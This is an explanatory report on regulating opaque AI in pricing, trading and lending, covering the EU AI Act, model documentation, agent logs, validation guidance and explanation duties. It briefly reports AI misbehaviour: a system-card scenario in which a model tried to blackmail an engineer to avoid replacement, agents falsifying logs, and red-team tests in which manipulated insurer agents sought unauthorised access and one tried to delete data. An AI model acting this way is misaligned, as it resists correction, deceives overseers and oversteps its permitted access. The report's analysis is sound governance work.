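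Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025) reports that a monitor will oversee RealPage for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, or four if the Justice Department decides further oversight is unnecessary, according to the law firm Reed Smith. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Newsday reports, and the settlement did not end separate suits by state attorneys general and tenants.

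In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, another law firm, Taft, tells landlords that the terms let them mostly carry on with business as usual. But a monitor can check the age and source of data without explaining the model, so limits on data are easier to enforce than a ban on collusive behaviour. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) gives some support to restricting data, because collusion in its simulations depended strongly on the information the programs used to set prices. However, programs can also learn to keep prices high from public prices alone, as those of Calvano and colleagues did.

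State and city laws have mostly followed the same approach. In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data. New York's law, in force since December 2025, goes further and forbids landlords to set rents with software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends prices. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and also bans coercing a firm into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. None of these laws clearly covers two firms that independently run their own learning programs on public prices.

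### Trading agents

The Wharton simulation of AI traders produced high profits in both ways seen in pricing experiments. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed speculators in a model market with learning programs. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as a repeated version of a trading game that Albert Kyle published in 1985. Each speculator in this game knows something about what an asset is worth, but heavy trading moves the price and reveals that knowledge. Speculators can earn more as a group if each trades less aggressively.

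Dou and colleagues explain that when there was little random trading and many investors ignored information, the programs kept up this restraint by retaliating in response to price movements. In other conditions, the programs learned badly. For example, a program might lose money on an aggressive trade through bad luck and then stop trying trades that would have made money on average.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling this collusion when the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, and American courts would probably agree. But whatever it is called, other investors are worse off because prices are less informative about what assets are worth.

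Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has become more concerned about AI trading agents. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 he warned that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility, Jakubowski reported. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee also considered how agents at different institutions might interact in its assessment that month.

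Firms' existing order limits and kill functions could help with sudden volatility. They would do little about the kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues simulated, because the programs in their simulation made their extra profits by trading less.

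## Model documentation and logs

A monitor who checks the age and source of RealPage's data depends on the records RealPage keeps, and anyone else who judges a system from outside depends on similar records. *Model documentation* is a written description of the model in general, covering its purpose, data, design, tests and known limits. A *log* is a time-stamped record that a system writes automatically as it runs, and it can be used to see how the model treated a particular applicant.

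Documentation can commit a supplier to claims that other people can check, even if nobody knows the model's reasons and neither documentation nor logs can record them. A supplier that cannot explain an individual credit score can still state that about 8 in 100 borrowers who score between 600 and 620 will miss three payments within two years, and a lender can count how many do. If the supplier states that it built the model for small loans to people with salaries, a lender that uses it for freelancers knows it has gone beyond what the supplier tested. A description of the training data lets an auditor look for groups that are missing from it. A dated list of changes lets the auditor find the version used to refuse a particular applicant, since testing today's model may reveal little about a decision from last year.

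### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply components with a sheet of test results and operating limits. Their datasheet is a list of questions about why someone collected the data, what the data contain, how people labelled them and who maintains them. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card* in 2019, which *MetaGAI* (2026) describes as a structured summary of a model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group.

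The large AI laboratories now publish longer documents called *system cards*. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. A system card covers both the model and the filters and other safeguards around it, and much of it reports tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. These reports can include unflattering results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025 and about 120 pages long, described a fictional scenario in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. But system cards can leave out much of the information that datasheets were meant to provide. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. The developer also largely decides which tests to run and report.

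### What the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems, which include credit models but not trading programs or ordinary pricing software. Under the Act, a system's *provider* is the firm that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. When a bank buys a credit model, the supplier is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer.

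Before selling the system, the provider must write its technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise. The provider must describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them, using datasheets where relevant. It must include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It must also state the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups, list foreseeable unintended outcomes, and record relevant changes over the system's life. A provider can do all this without being able to explain any of its system's outputs, because it can document what it trained a network to optimise without knowing what the network learned.

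The provider must keep this file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. Providers of credit models assess their own compliance, so an authority might never ask for the file unless there is a complaint or an accident.

The bank gets a shorter document, the instructions for use that Article 13 requires the provider to supply. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances known to affect that accuracy, foreseeable risks and the human oversight it needs. The provider has to give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and to describe the system's ability to help explain its outputs only "where applicable". A provider of an opaque model might well argue that the second requirement does not apply.

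Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor its operation. It specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a credit model, for example, must decide for itself which fields to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model, along with identifiers for the datasets and for the run that produced the model.

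Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Six months is short for lending, because a borrower may take a year or more to default and a refused applicant may take as long to find a lawyer. Banks will probably keep logs longer, because financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires. But if the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may control much of the log, so a prudent bank would write access to it into the contract.

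### Duties on makers of general-purpose models

Separate rules cover *general-purpose* models, such as large language models, which other firms build into their own products. Article 53 requires the maker to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The maker must also give information about the model to firms that intend to build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A maker that releases the model under an open licence with public weights is exempt from the duties to keep documentation and to inform other firms, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk.

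Makers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 participants helped develop it. The European Commission published a *Model Documentation Form* with the Code. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers" (firms that build on the model), and is not meant for the public. Makers must give downstream providers the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities get theirs only after the AI Office requests specific items and states its legal basis and purpose.

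A firm that modifies a model may become the provider of the modified version. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) limits that firm's commitments to the modification. This is reasonable, because the firm cannot describe training it did not do, but there may be no single document that describes the finished model. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both have the same legal duties as companies that signed the whole Code, and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

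### When the duties apply

The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 became law in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change the start date of the duties for general-purpose models.

| Systems covered | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for older ones |
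| High-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Smaller firms will be able to use a simplified form for the technical documentation. More importantly, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A supplier could start selling a credit model in November 2027 and keep selling it to private banks for years without the file that Annex IV requires. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant design change, and suppliers of opaque models have an interest in arguing that it would not.

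### One model from developer to bank

Suppose a developer trains a language model, a supplier adapts it to read bank statements and score loan applicants, and a bank buys the result. While testing the model, the developer notices that it often misreads negative amounts printed in brackets.

That finding belongs in the evaluation results that the AI Office can request, but the supplier may never hear of it. Annex XII, the minimum list of information for firms that build on a model, covers matters such as intended tasks, architecture, input formats, the licence and the type and origin of the data, but not test results. Article 53 also requires the information to give such firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, so the supplier would have grounds to demand the finding if it knew to ask. The developer might reply that its test results are a trade secret.

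The supplier then tests its own product on 10,000 statements, and the product reads 97% of them correctly. Only 200 of the statements belong to people with irregular incomes, and it reads just 80% of those correctly. The instructions give the bank the 97% figure. If half of the bank's applicants have irregular incomes, the bank should expect the product to read about 89% of statements correctly. The supplier's test logs would show the problem, but they are in the technical documentation, which the supplier does not have to give to the bank. The supplier may not know who the bank's customers are. Article 26 entitles the applicant to know that the bank uses a high-risk system, but not to know either of the supplier's accuracy figures.

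The 2026 amendments should reduce some of this loss. When a firm turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A provider that fails to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many legal departments will probably add such a clause to their standard terms. The supplier of a high-risk system and the developer of a model inside it must also agree in writing on the information and access the supplier needs. A small supplier may have little power to negotiate such an agreement with a large AI company.

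### What a log of an agent's actions must hold

Suppose an AI agent in a firm's accounts department pays €48,000 to a fraudster, after reading an email which claims that a contractor has changed its bank account. To reconstruct the payment, an investigator would need:

- The exact version of the model and its settings, because a supplier may update a model without changing its name.
- The full prompt, including the firm's standing instructions and any summary the agent had written of its earlier work.
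- The retrieved data, in this case the text of the email as the agent received it. A link to a web page or customer record is not enough, since the contents may have changed.
- Every tool call, with the values that the agent sent and the reply it received.
- Any approval, with the name of the person, the time, and what the screen showed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* notes that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, time stamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that these records are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The Citigroup case supports this, since a log of clicks would have shown that the trader overrode the warnings but not that most of the warnings were out of sight.

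Ordinary code that the agent cannot access should write the log, so that the agent cannot falsify it, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident. A full log also collects emails, bank statements and other personal data in one place, much like the investor records that critics of the American audit trail objected to. Firms will have to restrict access to the log and may have to delete parts of it sooner than an investigator would like.

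### Why the same input may not give the same output

The log would show that the email was in the prompt before the agent paid. To test whether the email caused the payment, the investigator could run the agent again without it. But language models usually generate each word partly at random, so an agent may behave differently on a second run even if nothing has changed.

Even if a firm turns off the random draw, so that the model always takes the most likely word, the output may still vary. Computers round the results of sums, and the order of addition affects the rounding. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of addition.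 When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ.

In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with its random choice of words turned off and got 80 different answers. When they made the computer add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A bank could ask its supplier for the fixed-order option for important decisions.

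An agent's surroundings may also change before a rerun. A search may return new pages, an account balance may be different, or the supplier may have retired the model, as when OpenAI deactivated the main model before outsiders could rerun it. The log has to store the original output because nobody can count on regenerating it. Reruns are still useful in large numbers. If the agent paid the fraudster in 90 of 100 runs with the email and in 2 of 100 without it, the investigator would have strong evidence that the email made the payment much more likely. A conventional credit model, by contrast, will normally return the same score when rerun if the firm has kept the weights, the applicant's data and the code that prepared the data.

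### How complete the published documents are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent edition, came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI received no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

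The fall in the average probably overstates how much companies changed. The researchers made several indicators harder, and four companies entered the index for the first time with scores between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 50. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024, which is better evidence of a decline. The index measures how much a company discloses, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer or its statements more accurate.

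Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments also focus on private disclosure. The Code's form fits this pattern. This may give regulators more information but leave researchers, journalists and small customers with less.

Model cards for openly available models have different gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. Only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered interpretability. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) likewise found that cards covered technical matters well but governance poorly, including how to report incidents. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18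 popular cards discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The share is probably lower among popular cards overall, because the typical card in the sample was more than twice as long as the typical popular card.

Counting sections also tends to overstate quality. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which studied machine-readable inventories of models' components, warns that a completed field can still contain little information. The information may also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what others got when they used the models. This is a particular problem for a supplier that builds on an open model, since the model card may be its only documentation.

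### Paperwork and enforceable claims

Critics complain that staff write documentation to satisfy a rule and nobody reads it. Knight Capital's yearly certificate of compliance is a good example. The complaint is likely to get stronger as AI takes over the writing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes software that drafts model cards, and a complete card is weak evidence of care if a program can produce one in seconds. Documents also go out of date, and in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for "living assessments, not stale PDFs", because a change to a model or the software around it can make a correct finding misleading within days. They also argue that publication alone cannot earn the trust of outsiders, who have good reason to doubt companies that assess themselves.

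Defenders of documentation reply that other people can test a written claim and a regulator can hold the firm to it. Knight's certificate did not protect the firm, but the SEC could compare the wording with the rule and find it inadequate without analysing the router. Similarly, under the AI Act, a firm that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. The authority has to show that the statement was false, which may be much easier than showing why the model failed.

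The claims in a model's documentation can be checked only if they are specific. Nobody can refute a model card's claim that a credit model "performs well across a range of applicants". But if the supplier predicts 8 defaults per 100 loans and a bank counts 15 after two years, the bank can take the discrepancy to the supplier or the regulator. Regulators could therefore get more out of the documents they already require by rejecting vague ones and testing a few of the claims themselves each year.

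## Validating and monitoring a model without a full explanation

Banks compared predicted defaults with actual ones long before they used machine learning. This comparison is part of validation, the independent testing of a model. Many of banks' current practices for opaque models come from guidance that American supervisors wrote in 2011, when most credit models were still simple enough to understand.

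### The American guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. It defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A credit-scoring method fits that definition even if some of its inputs are expert opinions. A program that summarises customers' complaints in words does not, because its output isn't a number.

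A model can do harm because it is wrong, or because a bank uses a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. The agencies wanted validators to look for both problems, and divided their work into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** Validators assess the quality of the design and the evidence for the methods and variables that the developers chose.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** They check that the bank has installed the model correctly and uses it as intended, and whether new products, customers or market conditions call for changes.
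- **Outcomes analysis:** They compare the model's predictions with what actually happened.

Opacity mainly affects the first part. If a scorecard deducts 15 points for each extra credit card, a validator can ask why and compare the answer with published research. A model that adds up hundreds of decision trees has no such number. The validator can still examine the training data and the developers' tests, but cannot review a rationale for each pattern the model learned. The other two parts require only inputs, outputs and outcomes, so a bank can carry them out on a model it does not understand.

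The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and enough influence to be heard. An opaque model weakens the challenge even when a bank's validators have all three, because the developer may be unable to answer their questions.

The 2011 guidance already let banks use models they could not fully check, provided they used those models more cautiously. When a bank could not use one of the main validation tools, the agencies expected it to tell senior managers about the model's limitations and compensate for them, for example by adjusting the output or restricting the model's use. Banks had to validate purchased models too, although they needed the supplier's help to judge the design.

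### The 2026 revision and its gap

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a looser text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps the three parts of validation and still covers purchased models, although the agencies now acknowledge that a bank may never receive the supplier's code, data or methods. They dropped the call for a review of every model at least once a year, and wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its staff. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

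Opaque models are now easier to validate because, when checking a model's theory is impractical, validators may instead use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance in a footnote that calls them "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered. The guidance therefore covers a credit model made of decision trees but not a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements, although the language model is probably harder to validate. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and said the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request imposes no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) pointed out in June, but it helps agencies decide whether to act.

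American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI themselves. The agencies had some reason to wait, since rules for models that produce estimates are a poor fit for agents that take actions. But banks are not waiting, and a month later the OCC thought they might expand their use of generative and agentic AI "for material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

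The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework concerns "super intelligence", the OCC's new name for AI following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This is a sensible way to rank opaque systems, because a bank can usually establish what a system can do even if it can't explain how the system decides.

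The framework is a weaker guide to what banks must do. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) says that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, but that banks may adapt how often and how independently they validate them. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have a separate playbook. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

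### Britain, Canada and the Financial Stability Board

British and Canadian supervisors define "model" more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, so a language model that writes assessments of borrowers can qualify. Banks must make a senior manager responsible for model risk, and may count poor explainability as part of a model's complexity when they decide how closely to validate it. SS1/23 applies only to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital, which leaves out many smaller banks.

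Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. It covers insurers as well as banks and lists a model's autonomy among the factors that can raise its risk rating. It takes effect in May 2027.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but has no power to bind them. Its June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposed twelve practices for all kinds of financial institution. It suggested that firms adopt more explainable AI "if appropriate and feasible" or consider compensating controls. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version, published on 15 October, covers agents, documentation and outside suppliers in more detail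 but remains voluntary.

A bank that runs the same agent in London and New York may have to validate it under British guidance, while American guidance leaves validation to the bank's own policies. Large international banks will probably apply the stricter standard everywhere because running two validation programmes for one system is awkward, but banks that operate only in America don't have that reason to adopt it.

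### Testing predictions against outcomes and rivals

*Back-testing* compares a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that its developers did not use to build it. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default. If the estimates are right, about 50 borrowers should default, and the number will usually fall between 36 and 64 if they default independently. A count of 80 would suggest that the model underestimates the risk of default, although a recession that hit many borrowers at once could produce the same result.

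A model can also be faulty when the count is exactly 50. If 4% of 900 salaried borrowers default and 14% of 100 freelancers do, the total is 36 + 14 = 50, but the model has badly underestimated the risk of lending to freelancers. Validators can find this by testing groups separately, as long as the groups are large enough and someone thinks to test freelancers as a group.

Back-tests of credit models have two further weaknesses. They leave out the applicants the bank refused, although the bank can reduce this problem by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and accepting the extra losses. Results also arrive late. If it takes two years to learn whether a loan is sound and the supplier retrains the model every quarter, the bank will be judging a model that is about eight versions out of date.

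A bank can learn about an opaque model quickly by running a simpler one alongside it. If the two models score 10,000 applications and disagree about 400, staff can read those files and look for a pattern, such as applicants who recently moved house. Disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and two models trained on the same faulty data may make the same mistakes. But the comparison narrows thousands of decisions to few enough for people to examine, and over time it shows how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

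### Stress inputs and limits on use

Validators can also feed a model unusual inputs. They might leave a field blank, double every applicant's debts, or raise one applicant's income while keeping everything else the same. If the score falls when income rises, they have found behaviour that the developer should justify or correct. These tests require only black-box access. Covering every combination of inputs is difficult, because even 20 yes-or-no inputs have more than a million, and real models use many more inputs.

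Testers of AI agents have to think like attackers. DIGIT describes a case from the FSB's final report in which testers at a large life insurer could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems the agents were not authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A back-test of the agents' ordinary work would probably not have revealed this, because customers do not normally try to manipulate an insurer's software.

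When tests leave doubts, the bank can limit how it uses the model. It might use an opaque credit model only for loans below £10,000, send applications near the cut-off to a loan officer, or return to an older scorecard when an input is missing. Under the 2026 American guidance, a bank with an urgent need can use a model before finishing validation if it applies suitable limits. These measures limit the harm from errors but do not correct them, and review by a loan officer adds little protection if the officer almost always follows the score.

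### Monitoring drift with the stability index

A model that passed every test last year may do badly this year because its customers have changed. Banks look for this *drift* with the *population stability index*, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the bank validated the model:

index = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

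The symbol ln is the natural logarithm. A band that has grown makes both factors positive and a band that has shrunk makes both negative, so every change adds to the total and none cancels out another. Suppose the bank expected 50% of applicants in its low-risk band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band, and now sees 40%, 30% and 30%:

| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
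|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.063 |

By custom, banks treat an index of 0.1 as a warning and 0.25 as a sign of major change, so 0.063 falls below the warning level. Yet the high-risk band has grown by half. If 2% of low-risk, 5% of medium-risk and 12% of high-risk borrowers default, and the bank lends to all of them, its overall default rate will rise by about a fifth, from 4.9% to 5.9%.

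The usual thresholds also don't depend on the number of applicants. With ten bands and only 100 applicants a month, random variation alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average, so a small lender would get frequent false alarms. A large lender can be sure that a value of 0.06 reflects a real change, so it would do better to estimate what the change will cost.

More seriously, the index measures changes in who is applying, not whether the model is still right about them. If a large local employer closes and the default rate doubles in every band, the index stays at zero as long as the mix of scores stays the same. Changes in small groups may also barely register in the index. If a data error moved a group that makes up 2% of applicants from the low-risk band to the high-risk band, the index would be about 0.003. A bank can calculate the index separately for each input and each large group,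 but it has to wait for defaults to learn whether each score still corresponds to the same default risk.

An agent may not produce scores, but a bank could apply the same formula to the kinds of action the agent takes, such as refunds and payments. The bank would notice if refunds doubled, but one payment to a fraudster among 10,000 would barely affect the index. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework mentions monitoring for rare but harmful events as well as average performance. Agents will probably need much more monitoring for such events than credit models do.

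### London's case for reliability without explanation

All of these tests can show that a model works without showing why. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that knowing a model works is often enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Evidence that these treatments worked justified their use. Medical theories have often been incomplete or wrong, so London thinks that insisting on explanations could lead doctors to choose less accurate tools and so harm patients. He recommends that developers demonstrate a system's accuracy at a particular task and that doctors use it only for that task.

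The argument also applies reasonably well to lending, because nobody has a very good causal theory of why one borrower defaults and a similar one does not. A loan officer's confident explanation of an applicant may be no more accurate than an old theory of disease.

A randomised drug trial measures the effect of the treatment, while a back-test only measures how well a model fits the results of past decisions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the danger. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One of the readable models had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals tended to put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home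 would have removed the care that kept them alive. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients, partly because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned.

The asthma rule would have scored well in a back-test on the hospitals' records. London could reply that nobody had shown the models to be reliable for deciding which patients to send home, only for predicting deaths under existing care. That is a good answer, but it makes his standard much harder to meet. A lender would have to show that its model works when used to decide who gets credit and on what terms, and historical records can't fully establish that.

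His standard is also hard to meet when failures are rare. If an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a serious error, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent that handles 10,000 payments a day could still make up to about ten serious errors in that time. The estimate holds only while the agent and its work stay the same, and a supplier can change a model far more easily than a manufacturer can change an approved drug.

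### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that people should use models they can understand, because an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If the explanation were completely faithful, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Her criticism includes popular methods, such as Shapley values, that divide a model's score among its inputs.

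Rudin disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When data come in meaningful columns, such as income and number of missed payments, many models often predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She found that a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2018 her team entered a readable model of loan repayment in a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and found it about as accurate as the opaque models they had tried. A readable model also lets a clerk or an applicant notice a mistyped input that changed the result.

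Other comparisons are less favourable to simple models. Stefan Lessmann and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight sets of credit data and found that several complex ones predicted default better than logistic regression, the industry's standard readable method. Small gains in accuracy matter to a large lender and to the creditworthy applicants it would refuse if it used a less accurate model. Rudin counters that researchers can build much better readable models than the standard one if they make the effort, and that suppliers have little commercial reason to sell a very short formula. As she partly accepts, her case is weaker for raw text and images, since nobody has a short list of rules that can read bank statements as well as a language model.

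Being able to read a model also doesn't ensure that people will catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, possibly because they had too much information to take in. They were members of the public estimating flat prices, and trained validators may do better. Still, the result is evidence against treating readability as a substitute for testing.

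Rudin also proposed, more modestly, that anyone who introduces an opaque model for an important decision should report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A bank would therefore run the rival-model test before buying. If the readable model predicts equally well, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one, since the bank would lose no accuracy by choosing the readable one. If the opaque model is clearly better, the bank at least knows how much accuracy it gains by giving up the explanation. An AI agent usually has no readable counterpart, so the bank would have to compare it with the staff or simpler software now doing the job, and measure their errors as carefully as the agent's.

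## Explanation methods and the duty to give reasons

A bank that chooses an opaque model because it predicts better must still write to the applicants it refuses. American and European law both entitle them to reasons, however complicated the lender's model is. Lenders therefore use methods that estimate, after the decision, which facts about an applicant affected it most. Whether these estimates are good enough depends on what each law requires.

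### What American lenders must tell a refused applicant

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal is an *adverse action*, and the lender must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot reply only that she failed to reach the qualifying score, as in "You scored 583 and we require 600."

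The official commentary on the regulation does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or for applicants who only just passed. It may also use another method that gives similar results.

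Those two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 35 for payment history. If all applicants average 40 for income and 50 for payment history, her largest shortfall is in income. If those who only just passed average 30 and 55, her largest shortfall is in payment history. So regulators accepted that even a simple scorecard may have no single correct ranking of reasons.

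The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to opaque models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to check the approximation. In the other circular, from 2023, it told lenders not to tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if the real reason was something else.

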